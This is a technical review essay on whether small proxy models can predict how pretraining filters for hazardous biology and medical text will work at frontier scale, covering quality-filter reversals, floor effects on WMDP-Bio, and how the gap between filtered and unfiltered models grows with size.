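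This doesn't necessarily make hazard filters harder to rank. Ranking depends on how large the differences between filters are compared with the noise between runs. Two filters might be indistinguishable on general benchmarks but differ clearly on the forget domain, because that is where they change the data. Their side effects are likely to be smaller and harder to measure, so small runs may be better at showing which filter removes more of the hazardous subject than at showing which does less damage to the retain domain.

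It is less clear whether the very low learning rate suits this purpose. The following argument is an inference that these studies did not test. At a very low rate, the loss mainly reflects alignment, and each document contributes to alignment roughly in proportion to its share of the data. Suppose one document in a thousand is hazardous. For every 100,000 documents in the original corpus, a filter with 98% recall leaves two hazardous documents, and one with 99% recall leaves one. Halving the number of hazardous documents that remain would make only a tiny difference in alignment.

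A model might learn a fact from those few documents at an ordinary learning rate, but at a very low rate its parameters may never move far enough to store it. Wang and colleagues found that after about 3,000 of 11,000 training steps, low-rate rankings already had a correlation above 0.95 with the target's. Rankings that settle so early probably depend more on broad features of the data, such as subject and style, than on rare facts.

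A low-rate proxy could rank the wrong filter higher, because text about dangerous biology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology. A filter that removed a lot of harmless biology but missed the most dangerous documents would still make the remaining data less similar to the hazardous test text, and so raise the proxy's loss on that text. A more precise filter might remove the most dangerous documents and barely change the loss.

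Researchers could test this by inventing facts, placing each in a known number of documents, and applying filters that catch different shares of those documents. If the filter rankings from proxies trained at a very low learning rate reflected how much related text each filter removed, while those at a tuned rate reflected how many of the invented facts the model had learned, the low rate would be the wrong choice for hazard filters, even though it works well for ordinary datasets.

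## When does the best filter change as compute grows?

Ordinary datasets mostly rank in the same order in small runs as in larger ones. The clearest exceptions involve quality filters, which remove text that seems unlikely to teach a model much, such as spam, website menus and garbled pages. Strict quality filters tend to do best in small runs, but lighter filters, or none at all, can overtake them as compute grows.

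### Strict filters force repetition

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run repeats it many times. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed that this repetition can turn a filter's advantage into a disadvantage. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs. A popular filter kept the 10% of pairs whose captions best matched their images. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on filtered data was 7.5 percentage points more accurate than the model trained on the whole pool, averaged over 18 tests. Past about 450 million examples, the unfiltered model was more accurate. By then the filtered model had trained on each of its pairs about 35 times, compared with three or four times for the unfiltered model.

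They model the error after n training examples as

y = a·nᵇ + d,

where d is the error that no amount of this data would remove and b is a negative number. The further b is below zero, the faster the error falls. Once the model has seen a pair k times, b shrinks to b × (1/2)^(k/τ), where τ is the number of viewings that halves it. Good data starts with a steeper b but uses it up sooner, because there is less of it to go round.

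The model's size stayed the same throughout this comparison, so more compute only meant longer training. Goyal and colleagues also warn that the reversal could come much later with a larger pool. CLIP learns by comparing image-text pairs, and ten times as many pairs allow a hundred times as many comparisons.

*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which up to about four passes over a dataset worked as well as new text, with diminishing returns after that. According to *InfoLaw* (2026), repeated good text eventually becomes no more valuable than poor text the model hasn't seen. This may take many passes. In German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over small, strictly filtered datasets beat a single pass over larger, less filtered ones, and one model was still improving after seven passes. A strict filter could therefore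 beat looser ones in every test run a developer can afford, but lose that advantage in the frontier-scale run.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a way to detect this in advance. If a scarce dataset of n tokens makes up a share h of a run of T tokens, the model trains on it T × h / n times. For example, a model trains ten times on a 120-million-token dataset that makes up half of a 2.4-billion-token run. A test run one-sixteenth as long with the same mix wouldn't get through the dataset once, so the dataset would look better than it will in the full run. Cutting the dataset to a sixteenth of its size as well brings the test run back to ten passes.

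The experiment testing this correction mixed a small set of good Wikipedia articles with ordinary web text. For a 1.17B-parameter model, a short run without the correction gave a share of web text that was 85 percentage points too low. With the correction, the error was 10 points. But for the smallest model, at 30M parameters, the correction raised the error from 25 points to 55. Each test run used a model of the same size as its target, so the experiment supports using shorter proxy runs better than it supports using smaller proxy models.

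### When no filter is best

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto varied model size as well as training length. They took random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters to a sample of about 670 million tokens.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words from a short list | 50.4% |
| Little repeated text within the document | 45.3% |
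| Written in English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three rules and similar ones) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, without duplicates and with a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on each version, often for many passes, and compared the lowest loss each version could reach on three other collections of text with any amount of compute. At 330M parameters and above, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered versions, and it did so sooner with larger models. At 15M parameters, it showed no sign of ever beating four of the five, even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes over the unfiltered sample. Someone testing only 15M models would have concluded that those four filters help no matter how long training lasts.

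The fifth filter, DCLM-Baseline, left only about 14 million tokens, so models trained on them might have done worse simply because they had too little text. The team therefore increased this to 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, and large enough models still did better when trained on the unfiltered sample.

### The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP

The crossover took much more training on larger samples. A 1B model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample to beat the best loss it could reach on the RefinedWeb version. It needed about three passes over a 2-billion-token sample and about ten over a 10-billion-token sample. The largest sample was 15 times the size of the smallest but required about 150 times as many training tokens. An 80M model reached a crossover on the smallest sample but not on the largest.

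From these results, Mohri and colleagues estimated the compute at which unfiltered text would begin to beat RefinedWeb for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, which covers all of Common Crawl before 2023. They fitted a power law relating this compute to pool size, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes over the pool. Both fits gave about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times the estimated compute of Grok 4 and ten times the 2030 figure in one forecast they cite.

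The agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because they describe very different models. By the formula C ≈ 6PD, the first implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the pool, and the second implies about 170 trillion parameters and four passes. The pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample in the experiments. The loss started to rise again after very many passes, so the crossover might never come if it requires too many. The estimate covers only RefinedWeb, and the crossover for another filter might be very different. The estimate is consistent with quality filters still being useful for today's frontier models.

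### Why larger models can use poor text

Scarcity explains part of the reversal, but the unfiltered text must also contain something worth learning. Mohri and colleagues tested how bad text can be and still help by shuffling all the words within other web documents and adding these documents to the 670-million-token sample. This harmed the 15M model. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330M model did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except when they outnumbered the normal text by eight to one. The researchers expected the model to benefit at that ratio too with more training. Strings of random letters were less useful, but they also did less harm as models grew.

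Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" close together, and the researchers suggest that a large enough model can learn from this. The model also has to recognise that a document is shuffled, so that it doesn't start producing shuffled text. Consistent with this, the shuffled documents didn't help the model predict the first word of a document, when it hasn't yet seen any text that would show whether the document is shuffled. The researchers also prove a version of the idea for a simple linear network. Poor text does no damage to the rest if the network has enough capacity to handle each kind of text separately, but the different kinds interfere if it has too little.

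This suggests that larger models should prefer lighter filters even when nobody repeats any data. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, found evidence of that. They ranked web documents by how closely they resembled questions from ten benchmarks, then trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of the tokens, without repeating any. The top 3% did best below about 10²¹ FLOP and the top 10% around 10²², and their scaling laws predict that the top 30% will do best beyond 10²³. The best percentage to keep was roughly

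4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

which grows by a factor of about 1.8 for every tenfold increase in compute. On a second corpus the exponent was 0.14, a factor of about 1.4.

Because of the difference in exponents, the two formulas give very different results at Grok 4's estimated compute. The first gives more than 100%, which would mean using no filter, while the second gives about a third. Mizrahi and colleagues fitted both to runs of no more than 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and they say a different kind of curve might fit better as the share approaches 100%. The trend was also slower when they kept the model at 6.6B parameters and only trained it for longer, so it seems to depend on model size as well as total compute.

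Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, looked for the same trend with a different filter, a classifier trained to recognise high-quality text. They found no clear trend once they allowed for noise, and they suspect that the other team's result comes from extrapolation. But their runs may have been too small to show the trend. Their largest listed model, with 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion training tokens, took about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and at that compute the 3% filter was still the best in the other study. It is still unclear whether the best share rises with compute for most filters.

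Strict filters can also do harm for a reason unrelated to compute. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) found that aggressive filtering lowered a language model's scores on many tests. Gao suspected that the filter's quality score only roughly measures usefulness, and that selecting too hard for it eventually makes the data worse. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering usually improved their models' answers to school science questions, but could make the models worse at predicting the high-quality text that the classifier was trained to recognize. The best filter therefore depends on the test as well as on compute.

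### What this implies for hazard filters

None of these experiments involved hazardous text, so any lesson for hazard filters is an inference. Developers use a quality filter to make a model better, and a hazard filter to make it worse at one subject. When a large model does better with unfiltered text, the quality filter has failed, because it removed text the model could have learned something useful from. That failure is not an argument against hazard filters, because if a large model also learns more than a small one from text about bioweapons, that is a reason to remove the text. Both kinds of filter also remove some harmless text, and this loss could change which of two hazard filters is better overall.

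Scarcity should matter less for hazard filters because they usually remove much less. Even after O'Brien and colleagues' heaviest filter, a model could train for as long as before by going over the remaining web documents only about 1.09 times. Subjects close to the forget domain may be an exception. Suppose a filter removes half of all biology text and the developer doubles the weight of what remains. The target model might then train on each remaining biology paper many times, while a short proxy run would not get through them all once. The proxy run would therefore understate the damage to the target model's knowledge of biology. Shrinking the corpus along with the run, as Zhou and colleagues did, would give a fairer test.

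The results with shuffled words are more worrying for token filters, which leave parts of hazardous documents in place, and for document filters that keep pages which only touch on the subject. A larger model might learn from such fragments which substances, organisms and techniques belong together, even if a small model learns nothing from them. That is still less than knowing a laboratory protocol, which depends on the order of its steps and the quantities in each, and shuffling destroys that information. The shuffled documents improved average loss on ordinary text, which is only weak evidence that a large model could piece together a protocol from fragments.

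Mohri and colleagues also describe an idealised large model that answers a question by a weighted vote among similar training examples. If 60% of the vote is for the right answer, a filter that keeps 80% of the right examples and 20% of the wrong ones raises that share to 86%. A hazard filter chooses text by subject rather than by accuracy, so it would tend to remove right and wrong examples in equal proportion. The right answer would then keep its 60% share even if the filter removed nearly every example. Real models usually need more than a handful of examples to learn something, so this is the extreme case in which the documents a filter misses would matter most.

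The damage a broad filter does to the retain domain could grow or shrink with scale. Rathi and Radford tried classifiers set to very high recall and low precision. With enough scale, these filters came closer to the ideal of a model poor at medicine but good at biology, because larger models could learn biology from the remaining text. A small run could therefore overstate the damage. But the broad filters also made models worse across the board, and if larger models would learn more from the discarded text, a small run could instead understate the damage.

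Which effect is larger probably depends on how much of the discarded knowledge also appears in the documents the filter keeps. Basic facts about cells are in thousands of documents, and a large model will learn them from whatever remains. A specialised laboratory technique might appear only in papers that a broad virology filter removes. The target model would not learn it, and the proxies would not reveal the loss if they were too small to learn the technique even from unfiltered data.

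## Can a small model show the effect of a hazard filter at all?

If a model is too small to learn a laboratory technique, dangerous or harmless, training it with and without a filter can't show whether the filter removed that technique. Suppose an unfiltered proxy scores 25% on a four-option test about weapons, which is the score expected from guessing. The filtered proxy will also score about 25%, whether the filter removed every hazardous document or none. This is a floor effect. The test is too hard for the unfiltered model, so filtering can't measurably lower the score.

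The same limit appears within a single model that has learned some parts of a subject better than others. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering did the most damage on the virus families whose proteins the unfiltered model predicted best. At both 650M and 3B parameters, the correlation between the unfiltered model's loss on a family and the damage from filtering was about −0.5. They measured the loss and the damage on separate halves of each family's proteins so the same random error couldn't affect both. In one filtered 3B model, about 78% of the total damage came from retroviruses, which the unfiltered model predicted better than any other family.

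How large a model must be to show a filter's effect also depends on the test. In the protein models, the effect appeared at a much smaller size on filling in hidden parts of viral proteins than on predicting mutations. A third test, predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch, fell in between. Filtering lowered precision on that test by 1.6 percentage points at 150M and 2.8 points at 3B, with no material drop at 35M or below. Some of the difference between tests may reflect the amount of test data rather than what the models had learned. The mutation test had only 31 viral datasets, so it could easily miss a small effect, while the first test used 5,161 viral proteins.

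### How far above chance is far enough?

Suppose the unfiltered model's accuracy is U, guessing gives c, and the filter removes a fraction f of the score above chance. The filter then lowers accuracy by f × (U − c). If each score has a standard error of s and the errors are independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √2 × s. For the drop to be at least twice that error, the unfiltered model needs

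U − c ≥ 2√2 × s / f.

Each score on a test of 868 four-option questions has an error of about 1.6 points from the limited number of questions alone. The unfiltered model would have to score about 39% for the test to show that a filter removes a third of the above-chance score. With only 100 questions, it would have to score about 66%. These figures are slightly too high because both models answer the same questions, so some of the error cancels.

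Chen and colleagues reported a 33% reduction, which is a drop of 2.9 points from a score only 8.7 points above chance. If both scores are off by the full ±0.4 points in opposite directions, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The filter very probably had some effect, since the drop is about five times its standard error, but the size of the effect is less certain.

Chen and colleagues don't say what the ±0.4 covers. At this accuracy, it would take about 14,000 questions to bring the sampling error down to 0.4 points, more than three times as many as WMDP contains. The ±0.4 presumably measures something other than sampling error, such as variation between repeated tests, so another set of questions about weapons could give a reduction outside that range. The 33% also comes from one of several thresholds they tried. If they chose that threshold partly because its result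 looked good, the true reduction is probably somewhat smaller.

Anthropic describes the models only as "medium" in size, so nobody outside the company can work out how far the result must be extrapolated to apply to a frontier model, or plot it with results from models of other sizes.

At the chosen threshold, filtering caused no significant drop on any of the harmless tests. These covered prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and the chemistry and biology questions where an overly broad filter would be most likely to lower scores. But floor effects can hide damage here too. If the unfiltered model knew little college chemistry, a filter that removed much of the chemistry in the corpus would barely lower its score. The published results give scores on the harmless tests only relative to the unfiltered model, so it is hard to tell how far they could have fallen.

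### What filtering did to a 6.9B model

O'Brien and colleagues dealt with the floor by training larger models for longer. Their 6.9B models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens from a mixture with more science and question-and-answer text. They compared two main filters. The "strong" filter removed everything the blocklist caught in both stages. The "weak" filter did the same with the web text, but in the final stage it sent the documents the blocklist caught to the classifier and kept those that passed.

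The researchers tested hazardous knowledge in two forms. In the multiple-choice form, the model is given the question with four options and picks one. In the completion form, it is given only the question, and they compare the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation, adjusted for length. The completion form is harder because the model can't compare the options with one another. Random guessing would score 25% in either form.

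| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all multiple-choice questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice without guessable questions | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, completion | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
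| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

Both filters clearly reduced hazardous knowledge and did little damage elsewhere. The size of the reduction is much less clear, because it depends on which questions are used and how they are asked. For the same pair of models, the weak filter cut the score above chance by 42% on all the multiple-choice questions, by 50% after the guessable ones were removed, and by 84% in the completion form. In a plain-language account of the work, O'Brien and colleagues write that their best filters brought WMDP-Bio close to random chance. The completion scores support this, but the multiple-choice scores stayed 9 to 16 points above chance.

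The model trained with the strong filter scores 24.4% on the completion test, which is also indistinguishable from guessing. The test therefore can't show whether the model knows nothing about the subject or just too little to answer these questions. To measure how much capability remains, a developer would need an easier test, just as they would to detect any filter effect in a weak proxy.

It is also unclear which filter is better. The strong filter did better in the completion form and on the full set of multiple-choice questions, but the weak filter did better once the guessable questions were removed. None of these gaps is larger than 2.4 points, and each model comes from a single training run. The paper also reports two different scores for the strong filter without the guessable questions, 35.4% and 34.7%. The 7-point rise on LAMBADA also suggests noise, since removing text about viruses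 is unlikely to improve a model's reading.

The weak filter did preserve more general knowledge. Its model lost 0.1 points on MMLU, while the strong filter's lost 1.7. The gap isn't purely due to strictness, because the weak filter's model also trained on more science. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents that filter removed with scientific ones that the blocklist had caught and the classifier had approved. They were surprised by how little harm removing nearly a tenth of the documents did, and concluded that removing too little is a more common worry than removing too much.

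A low score could also mean that a model has the knowledge but doesn't show it. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of papers about the forget domain. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still scored below the original unfiltered one. They did the same to a model protected by circuit breaking, a later stage of training that disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, and it soon returned to roughly its unprotected score. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid much of that model's protection, but it had no such effect on the filtered models. This is good evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out rather than hidden it.

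All of these models are the same size, so the experiment can't show how a filter's effect changes with model size, which O'Brien and colleagues leave to future work. Filtering removed 33% of the score in Anthropic's model and 42% or more in these, but we can't attribute the difference to model size because the two projects used different filters, training data and questions, and the size of Anthropic's model is unknown.

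### When 25% is the wrong floor

Subtracting 25% assumes that a model with no relevant knowledge guesses at random. Such a model could do much better on WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three larger language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the options and not the questions. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, and the second row of the table excludes these guessable questions.

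This could make a filter look weaker than it is. Chen and colleagues don't describe any correction for such shortcuts. Suppose 3 of their unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance came from shortcuts that filtering left intact. The filter would then have removed 2.9 of the remaining 5.7 points, or about half of the real knowledge rather than a third. If larger models are better at using shortcuts, the measured effect of a filter could shrink as models get larger, even if its effect on knowledge stayed the same.

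In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added documents full of deliberate errors about hazardous biology to the last stage of training, hoping to replace true knowledge with false. The filtered models' scores rose on several tests. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. A rise of a few points above 25% or a fall of a few points is therefore poor evidence that a small model has learned or lost hazardous facts.

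A model can also score at chance because it doesn't understand the question format. Rathi and Radford's models got 23% on a held-out set of ordinary multiple-choice questions before they were trained to answer them, and 66% after about 122,000 practice questions. Without that practice, a test of medical knowledge would have shown nothing. The 6.9B models had already seen plenty of question-and-answer text, and almost 99,000 more practice questions raised the hazardous-knowledge scores of both the filtered and the unfiltered model by only about 2 points.

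### Choosing an easier subject

Medicine is far easier to learn about than weapons, but even it was too hard for Rathi and Radford's smaller models. At 1.8B parameters, filtering lowered scores to around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, without noticeably hurting performance in other subjects.

They also asked these models common health questions and had another language model grade the answers. Token filtering made the correctness grades about ten times lower, and document filtering reduced them less. One answer from a token-filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. Grading written answers can show a difference between two filters even when models trained with either one do no better than guessing on exam questions.

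A result from filtering medicine still has to carry over to weapons, and one of the main differences between the two subjects is how much text there is about each. Small models can learn medicine largely because there is so much text about it. Rathi and Radford's document classifier labelled 18% of their training documents as medical, and more than three-quarters of all documents contained at least one medical token. By comparison, the hazard filter described earlier removed 0.94% of web documents at a threshold of 0.5. The corpora differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that medicine is about twenty times as common as the subject a developer would want to remove.

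Medical exams also test a different kind of ability, mostly knowledge of established facts. Rathi and Radford complain that existing tests either require abilities that only appear in large models or measure knowledge rather than capability. A model that can't name the treatment for a blood clot has clearly lost some knowledge, but that is little evidence of whether a filtered frontier model could plan an experiment and work out what went wrong.

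Medicine is nonetheless becoming a standard stand-in. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses it to test a method that suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining, on top of filtering. At 1B parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text with this method as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's loss on PubMed articles. A shared stand-in makes it easier to compare methods. But if medicine turns out to be a poor guide to weapons, all these studies will be wrong in the same way, so their agreement won't reveal the error.

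### Measuring loss instead of answers

Loss has no guessing floor, so Rathi and Radford could use it to compare filters on models as small as 61M parameters.

Average loss can mislead here because it counts every token equally, and few of the tokens in a hazardous document contain the hazardous information. Suppose a 1,000-token protocol has 20 crucial tokens for reagents, quantities and times. One filter lowers the model's probability for each of those from 0.5 to 0.05 and changes nothing else. Each crucial token's loss rises by 2.3, so the average rises by 0.046. Another filter doesn't affect the crucial tokens but removes so much ordinary biology from the training data that the loss on every other token rises by 0.1. The average then rises by 0.098. Judged by average loss, the second filter looks about twice as effective, even though the model still predicts the crucial tokens as well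 as it did without filtering.

Rathi and Radford reduce this problem by removing non-medical documents, and then unrelated tokens, from their test text. That helps if the remaining tokens are the ones that matter for the capability. They also warn that this measure somewhat favours loss masking, because testing how well a model predicts medical tokens is close to testing whether the masking ran correctly.

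A filter can cause a real rise in loss without making the model much worse at a task. Maiwald and colleagues found that one of the broadest filters barely changed the 3B protein model's mutation predictions for the virus family that includes influenza. Across nine datasets, the average correlation with laboratory results fell by 0.018. A developer who wants to rely on loss needs evidence that, in this subject, a given rise in loss goes with a given fall in what the model can do. That evidence has to come from models large enough to do the task.

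### Giving the model more of the subject

A developer can also study the real hazard and teach the small model more about it. Rathi and Radford trained on an educational selection of web text because even their 1.8B models did poorly on medical tests after training on the ordinary selection. O'Brien and colleagues made scientific papers about 23% of the final training mixture, partly to raise the unfiltered model's score on WMDP-Bio. Protein models are the extreme case. They are trained only on proteins, so models with well under a billion parameters can show the effect of removing viral proteins from the training data.

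The proxy then trains on a different mix of text from the target, which can distort the comparison. With more scientific papers in the mix, the filter has more hazardous documents to remove, but it may also miss more, and the filtered model could recover part of what it lost from the additional harmless biology. The first effect would make the filter look stronger and the other two would make it look weaker, so it isn't obvious whether a science-rich proxy overstates or understates the filter's effect in an ordinary corpus.

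Longer training partly avoids this problem. O'Brien and colleagues tested several public models on the multiple-choice questions that couldn't easily be guessed. Their own model scored 43%. Gemma 3 4B, which is smaller but was trained on far more data, scored 52%, and OLMo 2 7B, which is about the same size as theirs, scored 58%. Small models can therefore score well above chance on this test, so the developer doesn't have to switch to another subject. The obstacle is compute, because the developer has to do the longer run at least twice, once with the filter and once without.

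### From the stand-in to the hazard

Each of these methods requires a second inference besides the one from small models to large ones. Someone who measures PubMed loss in a 500M model has to assume that a filter's effect on loss reflects its effect on capability, that filtering affects medical knowledge and weapons knowledge similarly, and that both assumptions still hold in frontier models. WMDP-Bio requires a similar inference because its questions cover harmless knowledge related to weapons, and O'Brien and colleagues note that real misuse may also require abilities such as using tools. They also built their blocklist from the collection of papers that includes the sources of the test questions, so the filter may work better on this test than on hazardous knowledge in general.

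Small runs can't show whether medicine is a good stand-in for weapons. At the sizes where medicine is useful, models score too close to chance on weapons questions for a comparison. The test needs a model size at which unfiltered models score above chance on both subjects, and 7B should be large enough. A researcher could train one model without medical text and another without hazardous biology, using filters with the same recall, and see whether each loses the same share of its above-chance score on the subject its filter targets.

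O'Brien and colleagues have already published their unfiltered model and several hazard-filtered ones, so a first version of that experiment would need only one new run, with a medical filter and otherwise identical settings. If the two losses were very different, studies using medicine could still help developers compare filtering methods, but they would be a poor guide to how much weapons knowledge a filter removes.

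## Does the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grow with scale?

Three teams have trained filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, and in each experiment the gap between the two was wider for larger models. Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of web text. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues removed specialist papers and code (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026), and Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins.

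| | Rathi and Radford | Roland and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 61M to 1.8B | 50M to 5B | 8M to 3B |
| Compute of largest model / smallest | about 890 | about 10,000 | about 375 |
| Forget domain | medicine | cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp code | viral proteins |
| Basis for removal | a trained classifier | the source of the text | taxonomic labels |
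| Share removed | 18% of documents (document filter) | about 0.75% of tokens | 0.9% or 4.8% of sequences (the two broadest filters) |
| Training tokens per parameter | about 20 | about 20 | 39,000 at 8M, 105 at 3B |

The teams agree on the direction of the trend, but they measured the gap differently and found very different amounts.

### Measuring compute slowdown

To measure compute slowdown, Rathi and Radford trained unfiltered models of several sizes and recorded each one's loss on medical text. They plotted loss against training compute on logarithmic axes and joined the points with straight lines. For each filtered model, they read off the plot how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by that figure.

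At 1.8B parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. In compute-optimal training, compute rises with the square of model size, so a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a model about 5.5 times smaller. The 1.8B model trained with document filtering therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered 330M model, and the one trained with token removal did about as well as an unfiltered 22M model.

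The 7,000 figure is less certain because 22M is below the range of model sizes in the experiment. The 1.8B model used only about 890 times as much compute as the 61M model, so interpolating between them can't give a slowdown of 7,000. The paper also lists settings for a 13M model, but mentions using it only as a weak classifier. Unless that model was also in the unfiltered series, the 7,000 figure must come from extending the line below 61M. Either way, the filtered 1.8B model predicted medical text worse than the unfiltered 61M model, so the slowdown was at least about 890.

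A moderate difference in loss can also produce a very large slowdown. Suppose the unfiltered model's loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute and the exponent is illustrative. The filtered model's loss is then 19% higher at a 30-fold slowdown and 56% higher at a 7,000-fold slowdown. Token removal had a much larger effect than document filtering, but it didn't remove 230 times as much knowledge, even though its slowdown was about 230 times as large.

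Some papers invert the ratio. The formula in Rathi and Radford's own appendix divides the unfiltered model's compute by the filtered model's, which would give 1/7,000. Roland and colleagues also use this form and call it the compute ratio. A ratio of 1 means the filter changed nothing, and a ratio of 0.5 means a twofold slowdown.

Roland and colleagues also use a different baseline, an unfiltered model of the same size rather than a series of smaller ones. They fit a power law to its loss during training and find the step at which that loss equalled the filtered model's final loss. A large model partway through training can have a different loss from a small model that has finished training with the same compute, so the two methods could give different slowdowns for the same filtered model.

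Maiwald and colleagues report differences in loss and test scores rather than a slowdown. A growing difference in loss is a stronger finding than a growing slowdown, because the difference can shrink while the slowdown stays constant. Suppose the slowdown is always 100 and each hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss that training can remove. If this part is 0.5 for the unfiltered model, it is 1.0 for the filtered one, a difference of 0.5. With a hundred times more compute for both, the two values are 0.25 and 0.5, so the difference halves to 0.25. If the unfiltered model's loss falls more and more slowly with compute, the difference can grow, as it did in the protein models, only if the slowdown grows too.

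### How much the gap grew

Rathi and Radford found that the loss of filtered models on medical text fell along a flatter line than that of unfiltered models. If the unfiltered loss is proportional to C^−α and the filtered loss to C^−β, setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − β/α).

If β equaled α, the slowdown would be the same at every scale. The reported β is smaller than α, so the slowdown grows with compute. The filtered models still get better at predicting medical text as long as β is above zero, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

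Roland and colleagues covered a wider range of compute. About 99% of their training text was a core of educational web pages, ordinary code and general scientific papers. The other 1% was split equally among virology papers, nuclear physics papers, cybersecurity papers and Lisp code. Lisp is a fairly rare programming language, and it stood in for a company's private code. In the scaling experiment, the filtered models trained on the core and the virology papers, so the other three subjects were the forget domain. As the models grew, the compute ratio on those subjects fell, while performance on the core and on virology stayed steady.

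Their paper shows the filtered models' ratios at each size only in a graph. But the researchers tested two other methods, which keep each subject in a separate add-on that a developer can switch off, and both gave results close to filtering's at every size. At 200M, these methods gave compute ratios of 0.61 and 0.69 on the forget domain, or slowdowns of about 1.4 to 1.6 times. Filtering probably had a similar effect at that size, and therefore a much smaller one than in the medical experiment at 1.8B.

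Model size and the choice of baseline may explain some of this difference, but the removed subjects were also much rarer in the training data. The unfiltered 200M model trained on only about 10 million tokens from each removed subject, so a filter had little specialist knowledge to prevent. The web text in the core presumably also included some pages about computer security and nuclear physics, because the team removed text by source rather than by subject.

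The test text also differed. Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from theirs, while Roland and colleagues averaged over whole papers. That averaging dilutes the effect, because switching off a subject's add-on raised the loss mainly on a small number of specialist tokens.

Text about weapons is probably about as rare as text on these subjects, so a developer who tests a weapons filter on small models should expect a modest slowdown and not take it to mean the filter has failed.

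### Why the gap grows

Roland and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that a small model's progress in any subject comes mostly from learning how language works in general, which a filtered model can still learn from the remaining text. In their account, larger models learn more that is specific to the subject, which a filtered model can't learn from other text.

Another of their experiments on synthetic children's stories is consistent with this. They trained 26M-parameter models without stories on certain topics, such as alien encounters or deadlines. On the missing topics, these models had, on average, the same loss as the unfiltered model 78% of the way through its training. A model this small evidently learned most of what it knew about writing alien stories from stories on other topics.

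In both text experiments, the larger models also trained on more data, so either change could have widened the gap. In the protein experiment, every model trained on about 315 billion tokens and the gap still grew with model size, so a larger model can widen it without more data. But frontier models also train on more data, and this design can't measure the effect of that increase.

The fixed training budget may also have made the gap grow less with scale than it would in fully trained models. Maiwald and colleagues stopped after 150,000 steps, while the published ESM-2 models, whose design they copied, trained for 500,000. Stopping early affected the larger models more. On non-viral proteins, the unfiltered 3B model's loss was 0.125 nats higher than the published 3B model's, compared with a difference of 0.076 nats at 650M. The effect of filtering on viral proteins was still increasing at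 both sizes when training stopped, so longer training would probably have widened the gap.

### From loss to practical tasks

Neither text experiment shows how performance on practical tasks changes with model size. Rathi and Radford could use exam questions only at 1.8B parameters, and Roland and colleagues measured only loss. The protein experiment does show this change, through its test of mutation predictions.

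Removing all proteins labelled as viral lowered the correlation with laboratory measurements on viral proteins by 0.068 at 650M (p = 0.003) and by 0.124 at 3B (p = 0.0003), but made almost no difference at 8M. With scale, the filtered model improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered model on viral proteins but 99% as much on other proteins (confidence interval 96% to 103%), so the growing gap was specific to the forget domain.

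At 3B, the average drop was 0.342 on the six retrovirus datasets, which accounted for a little over half of the total drop. It was 0.294 on the three datasets for flaviviruses, the family that includes dengue, but with so few datasets the confidence interval includes zero. On the other 22 datasets, the average drop was about 0.04.

Filtering did the most damage where the unfiltered model predicted best, so a gap in weapons knowledge might widen first on the topics that models learn most easily. It could stay near zero on harder topics until the unfiltered model became large enough to learn them. An average over the whole subject would hide this difference between topics.

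The choice between a broad filter and a narrow one can also depend on model size. At 650M parameters, the broadest protein filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much, by 0.161 nats compared with 0.102. The advantage of broader filters grew with model size, so a small run could lead developers to underestimate how useful a broad filter would be for a larger model. In this experiment, even the broadest filter changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.006 nats at any size, but a broad text filter would probably do more harm to performance on neighbouring subjects.

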